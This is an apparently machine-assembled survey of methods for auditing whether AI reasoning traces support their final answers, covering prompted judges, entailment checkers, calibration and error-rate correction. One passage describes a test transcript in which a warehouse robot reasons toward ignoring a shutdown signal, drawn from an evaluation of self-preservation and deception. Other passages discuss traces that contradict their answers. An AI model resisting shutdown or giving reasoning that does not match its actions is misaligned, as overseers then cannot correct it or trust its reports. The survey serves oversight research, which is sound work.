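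In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the model had to judge whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. After ordinary training, the model wrote that the cone looks smaller and the trailer is further back in the scene. It concluded that the trailer is closer, but then gave the cone as its answer, which is correct. The model trained with CORA made the same observations and concluded that the cone is closer because of its "size and position". The trace now matches the answer, but the evidence hasn't changed, and the cone's smaller size is, if anything, a reason to think it is further away. The reasoning did improve in another example, where the ordinarily trained model misjudged which shapes a kangaroo was inside and the CORA model got them right.

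When Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of their classifier to provide the reward, inconsistency on the spatial benchmark was 6.0% rather than 7.4%. But accuracy was also 2.9 points lower, and the share of outputs whose trace and answer agreed but were wrong was 22.1% rather than 19.0%. Anyone choosing between the two models by inconsistency rate alone would pick the less accurate one.

The choice of evaluator can hide such problems. Cao and colleagues measured the final rates with GPT-5 instead of their own classifier, which guards against the classifier's quirks. But they had trained the classifier on GPT-5's labels, so neither would detect a trace whose conclusion matches the answer but whose reasons don't support it. To find out whether support has improved, researchers could delete the stated conclusions from traces generated before and after training, then have people judge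 whether the remaining reasons justify the answers.

Lin and colleagues come closest to such a test. They had legal and medical experts rate 50 responses on a five-point scale, with the conclusions left in. Correctness, which covered the logic of both the reasoning and the conclusion, averaged 3.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 3.5 with CLARITY. The rating for professional knowledge rose by the same amount, and readability rose from 3.1 to 3.2. These differences are small for a sample of 50, and part of any real gain may come from the harder questions rather than the consistency reward.

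## Are prompted language models better auditors?

A general language model can follow instructions that an NLI model can't take, such as ignoring ideas that the trace later rejects. To check conclusion match, an auditor can give the model the question, the trace and the verdict, and ask it to:

1. quote the conclusion that the trace finally reaches, or reply that there is none
2. quote the verdict
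3. decide whether the two agree
4. use only the text, without solving the problem or judging whether the answer is right.

The last instruction is meant to keep the judge from grading correctness. Even a judge that follows all four instructions will pass the running example, since "The bid meets the requirements" agrees with "compliant". To test support, the judge must also be asked whether the trace's reasons would justify the verdict under the tender's rules if all the trace's claims about the bid were true. Answering this requires solving part of the problem, because the judge must compare six weeks with 30 days. It should do that arithmetic but take its facts about the bid from the trace, and this is hard to enforce.

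### Six types of inconsistency

Santano built a prompted judge, called a scanner, for transcripts of AI safety evaluations. It returns a label, a confidence rating, summaries of the reasoning and the answer, and a short justification. Its instructions forbid it to assess factual correctness or to make claims about what happened inside the model. If the answer is missing, the label is "not applicable". Otherwise the scanner checks six types of inconsistency in order and assigns the first that fits, or labels the transcript consistent if none does.

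| Type, in the order checked | When it applies | Test transcripts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question | 4 | 0.80 |
| Contradictory reasoning | It argues for incompatible conclusions | 5 | 0 |
| Apparent confusion | It is incoherent but doesn't openly contradict itself | 4 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning reversal | Its final conclusion differs from the answer | 7 | 0.75 |
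| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points it raised | 7 | 0.62 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | It is too thin to have produced the answer | 5 | 0.83 |

The last two types cover more than conclusion match, but none of the six covers whether the reasons are good. The tender trace whose only objection is that the bidder has an office abroad would probably pass, because it discusses the bid and reaches the same conclusion as the verdict.

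The recall figures come from a benchmark of 60 transcripts, which also includes 15 consistent ones, 8 where the check doesn't apply and 5 borderline cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the originals for a test of behaviours such as self-preservation and deception. Santano left the consistent ones alone and edited the reasoning or the answer in the others. In one edited transcript, a warehouse robot decides in its reasoning to ignore a shutdown signal, but the edited answer accepts the shutdown.

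With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.73 and 0.63, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 0.92 and 0.39. DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to produce output in the required format, which may explain some of its low recall.

The recall figures for each type are only approximate. One type has a reported recall of 0.75, which is impossible with seven transcripts, and three other rows have the same problem. The numbers would fit if Santano had counted one borderline case under each of those four types, but the paper doesn't mention this.

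Opus 4.6 labeled none of the contradictory transcripts as contradictory. It may still have flagged them as another type, although Santano had fixed the order of the checks partly to stop the scanner from choosing a familiar type, such as reversal, when contradictory reasoning fits better. It labeled every consistent transcript correctly, and its "consistent" labels had a precision of 0.94, which suggests that it wrongly passed only about one transcript. If so, much of the shortfall in overall recall comes from choosing the wrong type, and recall would be above 0.71 for an auditor who only needs transcripts flagged, whatever the type.

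There are also reasons to expect the scanner to do worse on other data. Santano revised it many times and chose the model by its results on this benchmark, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated. The inconsistent transcripts also contain edits that the consistent ones lack, which the scanner may be able to recognize without detecting the inconsistency.

### What the scanner flagged in real transcripts

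Santano then ran the scanner on unedited transcripts from three models and found inconsistency rates between 0% and 26%. The 0% result comes from an evaluation with one transcript per model. On open-ended moral questions, the rate was about 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. On three sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, DeepSeek's rates were 12% to 17% and gpt-oss-120b's were 2% to 7%. Gemini's rates were 6% on one set and 26% on another.

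Santano suggests that models treat the reasoning as a formality when the answer is a single letter. The published examples point to another cause, which is that the scanner didn't always receive the reasoning.

Gemini's interface returned only a summary of its trace. In one example, the model has to guess which stage of its development a piece of configuration code came from. The summary leans towards pretraining, but its last paragraph favours evaluation, and the model answers pretraining. The scanner reported a reversal with high confidence. That is a fair reading of the summary, but the full trace may have returned to pretraining before the answer. The most common flag in the set where Gemini reached 26% was perfunctory reasoning, and summarising a trace can easily make its reasoning look perfunctory.

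One DeepSeek transcript has no trace, only the answer "(B) No". The scanner labeled this absent reasoning, again with high confidence, although Santano defines that type as text that fails to reason. Absent reasoning made up most of DeepSeek's flags on two of the three multiple-choice sets. A missing trace is worth reporting, but it can't conflict with anything, so an auditor should count such cases separately, as with refusals.

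The third example looks like a false alarm. gpt-oss-120b was asked whether to speed up drilling that might kill organisms. It considered offering general remarks, then decided on "a brief refusal" and gave one. The scanner flagged the answer for leaving out the general remarks.

Santano doesn't report how many of the flags a person confirmed, so the rates are best read as the share of transcripts worth a second look. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the rates also partly measure how the traces were stored or returned.

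### Auditing models that act as judges

A model that reviews or grades something already gives a verdict with reasons, so the same check applies to it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python functions meet a written requirement. They used over 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty function. One prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation, and a longer one also asked for corrected code. GPT-4o then labelled each pair of verdict and explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, with instructions not to judge the code. Both contradictory and unclear pairs count as inconsistent.

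With the shorter prompt, GPT-4o gave 24 inconsistent reviews and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 185, roughly 2% and 13% of their respective reviews. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o's count rose to 39 and Gemini's fell to 128. The two prompts aren't strictly comparable, because the longer one asks for an explanation only if the verdict is "no".

The models also erred in different directions. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, it rejected code that its explanation defended. In 88% of Gemini's 147, it accepted code that its explanation criticized. Gemini had 313 inconsistent reviews over both prompts, so more than half were apparently unclear rather than contradictory, and leaving those out would more than halve its inconsistency rate.

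Jin and Chen report no human check of these labels. GPT-4o also graded its own explanations as well as those of the other four models, so its low count may partly reflect leniency towards its own writing.

The consistency check also misses the most serious problem in the study. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct functions in one benchmark when it gave only a verdict, and more than half when it also had to explain its verdict. Across all five models, 48% of the explanations for false rejections described a logic flaw that didn't exist. Such an explanation supports its verdict, so it passes the check. *RAudit* (2026), which audits reasoning without access to the correct answers, has the same limit. Its checks can find a conclusion that doesn't follow from its derivation, but they can't correct a derivation that is biased throughout.

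In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited models that grade medical and scientific answers against a rubric. For each criterion, the grader gives a true or false verdict and a critique, and GPT-OSS-120B checks whether the critique supports the verdict. It may accept "true" only if the critique supports every required part of the criterion, but "false" if the critique identifies a single part that is missing or wrong. It must reject critiques that are too vague. This prompt is closer to a test of support than most of those described so far, and its rule would work for tenders, where one missed requirement is enough for "non-compliant".

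One study compared different ways of asking for the grades in eight settings, which combined two graders, two domains and answers from two models. In seven of the eight settings, true-or-false verdicts were more consistent with their critiques than scores from 0 to 10 were. Asking for all the criteria at once made the smaller grader, Qwen2.5-3B, much less consistent, but had mixed effects on GPT-OSS-20B.

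In seven of the eight settings, consistency was also higher when the grader wrote its critique after the verdict instead of before it. A critique written afterwards can't have influenced the verdict, so a high consistency score here is no evidence of causal faithfulness.

The auditor's input also includes the answer under review. Like an entailment checker whose premise includes the bid, the auditor may approve a verdict because the answer supports it, even if the critique doesn't. The study reports no human validation of the auditor. The study's reference labels for the grades come from a majority vote of three models, including the auditor.

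### Missing premises

*Critical or Compliant?* tested which flaws prompted judges overlook. It took clean traces about the morality of 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and either removed a sentence that the judgement depended on, contradicted one, or added an invented detail. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then looked for errors. They found 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the inventions, but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. The paper also had 800 people read one trace each. Of those shown a contradiction, 69% noticed an error, compared with 39% of those shown an omission.

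Unlike a contradiction, an omission gives the reader no sentence to point to. Some omissions are also harmless. If a tender trace leaves out the 30-day limit, a judge that has the tender's rules can supply it, and the verdict may still be well supported. The researchers acknowledge that some readers may have found the missing step too obvious to mention.

How the judge was asked made a large difference:

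| Prompt | Clean traces wrongly flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Inventions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines the three types of error | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also asks whether a necessary premise is missing | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the errors helped the judge without adding false alarms, but telling it to look for omissions made it report many that weren't there. Suppose 20 of 200 tender verdicts rest on a trace with a missing premise. At these rates, the second prompt would find about 16 of them and wrongly flag 36 sound traces, while the third would find 18 and wrongly flag 90.

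False alarms also make natural error rates hard to interpret. With the second prompt, the judge flagged errors in 23% of GPT-5.2's own unedited traces. If it wrongly flagged 20% of clean traces there too, only about 4% or 5% of the traces would contain a real error.

### Breaking the claim into parts first

A judge may also do better if it works through the claim piece by piece. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CLATTER* on claims from search engines, question answering and summaries, each paired with a source document. Their prompt has the model split the claim into smaller claims, look for evidence on each, label each as supported, contradicted or neutral, and accept the whole claim only if every part is supported.

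This prompt raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.8 points over a plain request for a decision. The gain for four standard models was about half as large. Another prompt had the reasoning models write questions about the claim and answer them from both texts, which raised their accuracy by about 2 points.

In a smaller test with all eight models, splitting the claim into smaller ones lowered average accuracy on its own, from 74.1% to 73.3%. Separating "contradicted" from "neutral" then raised it to 75.0%, and requiring evidence for each smaller claim raised it to 76.4%. In a sample of reasoning that the researchers checked by hand, DeepSeek-R1 handled the evidence correctly for 97% of the smaller claims with the full instructions, compared with 72% without them.

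Nobody has run this test on reasoning traces, but the method suits a "compliant" verdict well. The judge would check "the bid meets the deadline" and "the bid is under the price cap" separately, and the running example would fail on the first. A "non-compliant" verdict needs a different final rule, the one Zhang and colleagues use for "false", under which one failure is enough. If the judge instead split the verdict into "the bid misses the deadline" and "the bid exceeds the cap" and required support for both, it would reject a sound verdict about a bid that is only late.

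Splitting a claim can also hide an error in how its parts fit together. Eliav and colleagues give the example of two athletes named Ann Jansson, one a footballer and the other a race walker. A claim that the footballer won the race walker's medal splits into two statements that each look true. The researchers told the models to check for such mix-ups, but no model reported one in the sample they read by hand.

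### How prompted judges compare with entailment checkers

No study described here has compared a current entailment checker with a current prompted judge on the same traces, using people's judgements of whether each trace supports its verdict as the standard. Santano, Jin and Chen, and Zhang and colleagues used only prompted models. *Critical or Compliant?* comes closer because it also used two ROSCOE scores, one of which relies on an NLI model, on the edited traces. The NLI-based score got clearly worse when the edit added a contradiction and hardly changed when the edit removed a premise. But the study measured only the change from each clean trace to its edited version, to confirm that the edits had worked, so the result can't be compared with the judges' detection rates.

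In REVEAL, the nearest direct comparison, every prompted model beat the T5 checker at judging single inferences. The evidence on claims about documents conflicts. Prompted models and trained checkers scored nearly the same on LLM-AggreFact, but in the CLATTER study, MiniCheck scored 56% to 66% and o4-mini, with a plain prompt, scored 73% to 86% on the same three datasets. Those datasets come from LLM-AggreFact, where MiniCheck's average was much higher, so CLATTER's setup may have put MiniCheck at a disadvantage. Prompted models are probably better at recognizing when a conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because they can combine sentences and do arithmetic.

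Agreement with experts is much weaker where the reasoning is hard to assess. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether passages extracted from human rights cases were enough to explain the outcome. In a sample of only 30 documents, their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is the level expected by chance). *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate legal reasoning. The models agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.16 to 0.33. The annotators barely agreed on how comprehensive the reasoning was, so even an excellent model might have had a low correlation on that measure. Still, agreement among several models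 is clearly no substitute for human labels.

Judges also have weaknesses that a comparison on ordinary traces may not reveal. They rely on prior belief, and using GPT-4o-mini's judgements as a training reward led to lower accuracy.

Entailment checkers are far cheaper than prompted language models. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4 cost over 400 times as much as MiniCheck. Prices have changed since, but a judge that writes out its reasoning still has to generate many tokens for each check, and CLATTER's instructions add more. The difference hardly matters for a few hundred tender verdicts, but it could for a system that produces millions.

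An NLI model with fixed weights also gives essentially the same score each time it reads the same text, while a prompted judge may not. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a judge checked 200 outputs twice for false premises in the reasoning and gave different answers on 16 of them. Repeatability depends on the type of flaw. *Critical or Compliant?* asked a judge about the same traces five times, and the judge found the contradictions in every call. On traces with an omission, it found the omission in 28% of calls, and for 58% of these traces it missed the omission in all five. Repeating the check would therefore have caught some of the missed omissions, but not most.

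The clearest advantage of a prompted judge is that it can explain its flags. A low entailment score shows a reviewer which trace to check but not what to look for, whereas Santano's scanner lists the points that the answer supposedly ignored. In the drilling example, that list was enough to show that the flag was probably wrong. But the explanation is also a set of reasons for a verdict, and the two audits of judges found that such reasons don't always support the verdict. A reviewer should check the flag against the quoted trace rather than the judge's account of it.

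## What does a score mean, and where should the threshold be set?

Most checkers return a number between 0 and 1, and the auditor chooses a threshold below which a person reads the output. Few checkers are calibrated well enough for a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance that the trace supports the verdict.

AUC, the measure used in many of the studies above, depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. *Calibration* depends on their actual values. A checker is calibrated if about 80% of the traces that score around 0.8 support their verdicts, about 30% of those that score around 0.3 do, and so on.

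The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the outputs into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its verdicts that people judge supported:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |share supported in bin m − average score in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 200 tender verdicts:

| Scores in the bin | Verdicts | Average score | Share supported | Gap |
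|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.5 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.145. But a low ECE doesn't make a checker useful. If 90% of verdicts are supported, a checker that gives every trace 0.9 has an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish supported verdicts from unsupported ones.

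Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, measured both properties for six ways of detecting wrong answers, using 600 responses from four small models. These are five of them:

| Method | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates its own confidence | 68.8 | 0.390 |
| Agreement among five sampled responses | 63.8 | 0.372 |
| NLI model | 58.4 | 0.368 |
| Spread of meanings among sampled responses | 52.7 | 0.083 |
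| Prompted judge | 51.0 | 0.392 |

The best-calibrated method ranked responses barely better than chance. The NLI model put 74% of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0, whether or not the response was wrong. This is weak evidence about current checkers, partly because Cherif reversed the scores of three methods after finding they ran in the wrong direction. But it does show that a good result on either calibration or ranking is little evidence of a good result on the other.

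Prompted judges tend to be overconfident. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats this as established. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models and found gaps between confidence and accuracy at both ends of the scale.

### Adjusting the scores

An auditor with some labelled outputs can often repair calibration with little effort. *Temperature scaling* converts a score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back to a score. With T = 1.75, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.84 and a score of 0.5 doesn't change.

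Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) used this value in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They trained a small classifier on about a million examples to decide whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. Its scores were already reasonably calibrated, and scaling made the calibration nearly perfect. Its accuracy stayed about the same over a wide range of thresholds. Their task is closer to checking whether two conclusions match than to checking whether reasoning supports a verdict, so a support checker will probably have more borderline cases and be more sensitive to the threshold.

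*Platt scaling* fits two constants instead of one, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)* (Chandler, Surve and Su, 2024) combines yes/no answers from several GPT prompts into one probability that a summary is consistent with its source. For one combination of nine prompts, Platt scaling fitted on other datasets reduced the ECE on news summaries from 22.8% to 5.3%. Balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Neither kind of scaling reorders the scores, so neither helps a checker that can't separate good traces from bad ones.

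Good calibration overall can also hide errors within groups. Suppose a checker gives a score of 0.8 to 100 acceptances and 100 rejections, and the reasoning supports 90 of the acceptances but only 70 of the rejections. The score is right on average, but too low for acceptances and too high for rejections. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts scores within groups, some based on the question's topic and others on the reasoning trace. For tenders, the verdict is an obvious way to group scores because the checkers have trouble with negation.

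### Moving a threshold to new data

Summarization studies have often used labelled examples from each dataset to choose a separate threshold for it. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) describes this practice for the SummaC benchmark, where the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6% across its datasets. *TRUE* mainly reports AUC, which needs no threshold. For datasets with development examples, it also picks the threshold that maximizes √(share of inconsistent texts caught × share of consistent texts passed).

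These results show what a checker can do once someone has labelled local data. Tang and colleagues found that, for every checker they examined, the best threshold was higher for CNN and Daily Mail summaries than for BBC summaries. BBC summaries reword the article more, so even the good ones score low. With separate thresholds, SummaC's learned variant scored 70.3% on the newest CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the best result there. In a second comparison, with a single threshold and a slightly different selection of data, it scored 61.0% and QuestEval came first with 70.2%.

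Chandler and colleagues set thresholds on three datasets and tested them on a fourth, which is closer to what an auditor would face. SummaC's learned variant scored between 45.2% and 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. AlignScore did better, scoring between 62.3% and 70.2%. The researchers suggest that summary length and the proportion of errors may change the best threshold, but they didn't test this.

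Cherif's results show how much F1 depends on the proportion of errors. Thresholds chosen on questions that the models nearly always got wrong had an F1 of only 0.06 on a set where 2.5% of responses were wrong. Flagging every response would have scored 0.05. On two sets where 74% and 93% of responses were wrong, the same thresholds had F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.85, but these were still below the 0.85 and 0.96 that flagging every response would have scored.

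*MiniCheck* avoids tuning by using the midpoint of the score range, usually 0.5, as the threshold. This makes comparisons between checkers fair, but it gives no reason to think 0.5 is the right threshold for separating supported verdicts from unsupported ones. An auditor who applies a threshold from a summarization paper to reasoning traces is making a bigger change in the kind of text being scored than any of these studies did.

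### Choosing a threshold

With calibrated scores, costs can determine the threshold. If a review costs £10 and acting on an unsupported verdict costs £200, a review that would catch the problem is worth paying for when the chance of an unsupported verdict exceeds 10/200, or 5%. The auditor should therefore flag every score below 0.95. If the scores rank outputs well but aren't calibrated, this calculation is meaningless, and it is simpler to review as many of the lowest-scoring outputs as the budget allows.

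*Conformal* methods offer a guarantee without requiring calibrated scores. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) sets its threshold using only known failures. To do the same for verdicts, suppose an auditor has 99 unsupported verdicts and wants to catch 90% of future ones:

1. Score the 99 verdicts and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Use the 90th score as the threshold.
3. Flag every new output that scores at or below it.

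A new unsupported verdict is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the sorted scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. If sound traces score about the same as unsound ones, the auditor will flag about 90% of the sound ones too.

Other conformal methods filter the text itself. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes one that splits a response into claims and keeps only those whose estimated risk is below the threshold.

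All of this relies on *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the labelled cases and the new ones could have come from the same pool in any order. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used each of two summarization datasets to calibrate for the other, and most settings missed their 90% target. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and tested on claims from Qwen3-4B. The share of accurate claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict. Some entailment-based scores still met the target, but they had much less power, the ability to keep true claims.

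*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new prompts. It needs enough prompts from the new domain to estimate how they differ from the labelled examples, but it doesn't need labels for them. This helps when the mix of questions changes, but is less likely to help when a new model makes new kinds of mistakes on the same questions.

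### Why most flags can be wrong

The classifier that Cao and colleagues trained caught 75.7% of inconsistent mathematics traces and passed 86.1% of consistent ones. About half of the test traces were inconsistent, so about 84% of the traces it flagged were actually inconsistent. The table applies these rates, and the rates for puzzles (97.5% and 97.1%), to 1,000 traces of which far fewer are inconsistent.

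| Subject | Inconsistent traces | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 | 76 | 125 | 38% |
| Mathematics | 20 | 15 | 136 | 10% |
| Puzzles | 100 | 98 | 26 | 79% |
| Puzzles | 20 | 20 | 28 | 41% |

If only 1% of traces were inconsistent, 5% of the mathematics flags would be correct. Santano's scanner flagged two models at about that 1% rate on moral questions.

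When failures are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than reducing misses does. In the second row, catching the same share of inconsistent traces as on the puzzles would raise the share of correct flags only from 10% to about 13%, whereas passing the same share of consistent traces as on the puzzles would raise it to 35%. A stricter threshold for flagging passes more consistent traces, but it also misses more failures.

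Flags may still be useful even if only 10% of them are correct. Reviewers would read 151 traces to find 15 of the 20 failures, instead of reading all 1,000 to find all 20. But a flag this unreliable isn't enough reason to reject a verdict automatically.

### Estimating the rate from imperfect flags

In the second row, the checker flags 15.1% of traces when only 2% are inconsistent. The share of traces flagged is therefore a poor estimate of the inconsistency rate, and it can be too high or too low. Godbole and Jia compared two checkers that had the same balanced accuracy on summaries of media interviews. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, and a small MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2 points.

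An auditor who knows the checker's recalls can correct for this. Let r be the true inconsistency rate, s the share of inconsistent traces that the checker catches, and c the share of consistent traces that it passes. The share it flags is then

f = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

and solving for r gives

r = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. With f = 0.151 and the recalls for mathematics, it gives 0.012 / 0.618, or 2%, as it should.

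The auditor has only estimates of s and c. If the estimate of c were 0.88 instead of 0.861, the corrected rate would be 4.9%, and if it were 0.84, the rate would be below zero. Errors of this size are normal, since even with 200 labelled consistent traces, the estimate of c has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build their confidence interval from this variance:

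variance of r = [f(1 − f)/n + r² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/b] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of traces checked, and a and b are the numbers of labelled inconsistent and consistent traces. With n = 1,000, a = 100 and b = 200, the standard error is about 4.3 percentage points, more than twice the 2% rate being estimated. Most of this error comes from uncertainty about c, so extra labels should mainly go to consistent traces.

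It may be better to skip the correction. If people labelled a random sample of 300 outputs and counted the failures, the standard error would be about 0.8 points. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. None of the seven judges they examined did better than using the labels for a direct human estimate, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The correction is more useful when failures are common and the checker is good.

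Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that another estimator, PPI++, copes better with weak judges. It starts from the rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

r = labelled rate + λ × (share flagged among all outputs − share flagged in the labelled sample)

The method sets λ to reduce the variance. If the flags carry no information, λ should be close to zero, which leaves only the human estimate. The labelled outputs must come from the model under audit. Lee and colleagues show that this kind of estimate becomes biased if failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the outputs as a whole.

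*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case that no formula can correct. A judge monitoring transaction agents flagged nothing in one batch, but a 0% rate from an unreliable judge puts no limit on the true rate. The paper also warns against mixing units, such as using recall measured over failure patterns to correct a rate measured over conversation turns. An auditor would make the same mistake by using recall for single steps to correct a rate for whole traces.

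*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to report a correction properly. A model judged whether points from different reviews were similar, and its judgments matched human labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers resampled both the papers and these error rates 10,000 times to get an interval. They also acknowledge that they assumed, without testing, the same error rates for pairs of human reviews, which their labelled set didn't include.

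### What the labels can settle

All these calculations use human labels as the ground truth. In the datasets that Tang and colleagues pooled, agreement between annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.81, and 100 summaries had conflicting labels in different datasets. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) found that at least 6% of the examples in this collection were mislabelled. Labelling reasoning is no easier, since agreement on REVEAL's inferences was only 0.46.

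When failures are rare, small labelling errors greatly distort a checker's measured performance. Suppose 20 of 1,000 traces are inconsistent, and annotators find all 20 but also mark 2% of the sound traces as inconsistent. They will report about 40 failures, so a perfect checker, which flags only the 20 real ones, would appear to miss half.

Annotators sometimes disagree because they have different ideas of what counts as a failure. If a trace gives a relevant but incomplete reason, one annotator may fill in the missing step and another may not. The auditor should settle this in the instructions, which also means deciding how to treat an NLI model's neutral label.

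*TRUE* counts both neutral and contradicted claims as inconsistent. A detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares a response with other samples from the same model, uses only the probability of contradiction. Two traces can have the same entailment score of 0.30 and call for different treatment:

| Trace | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only to the bidder's office abroad | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
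| Argues for the opposite verdict | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

These scores are invented, but they show why a single threshold on entailment is too crude. The second trace deserves prompt review, but a neutral result may only mean that the checker failed to combine two sentences. Ignoring neutral results would miss the office abroad example, while counting them all as failures would inflate the inconsistency rate. It is better to list neutral results separately and have people label a sample of them.

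### Validating a checker before use

Godbole and Jia advise users to check these metrics against human judgement in each new domain and on each new system. For an audit of verdicts, that could work as follows:

1. **Fix the question.** Decide whether the label means conclusion match or support, and whether it applies to a step or the whole trace. Give the annotators the same rules and evidence as the checker.
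2. **Label a random sample of real outputs.** At least two people should label each one without seeing its score, and the auditor should report how often they agreed. The sample must include outputs that the checker passes, because those are the only place to find its misses.
3. **Add edited failures.** At a rate of 2%, a random sample of 300 contains about six failures, too few to measure recall. Edited traces can supply more of each type, such as a reversed conclusion, a missing premise or an irrelevant reason. Report them separately from the natural failures, since edits may be easier to spot.
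4. **Choose the threshold on one half of the labelled outputs and test it on the other.** Otherwise the results will look better than they should.
5. **Report recall by type, with the counts.** If the checker catches 15 of 20 missing premises, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 53% to 89%. An overall recall of 75% could also hide a type that it never catches.
6. **Repeat the check when anything changes,** including the audited model, its prompt, the checker or the kind of question.

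Fiedler's results show why the audited model belongs on that list. Two judges graded exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each judge's quality by s + c − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The stronger judge scored 0.64 on Gemma's mathematics answers and 0.67 on Qwen's, but 0.18 and 0.53 on their biology answers. When Fiedler used a judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct the results for both models, the worse model came out confidently ahead in one biology comparison.
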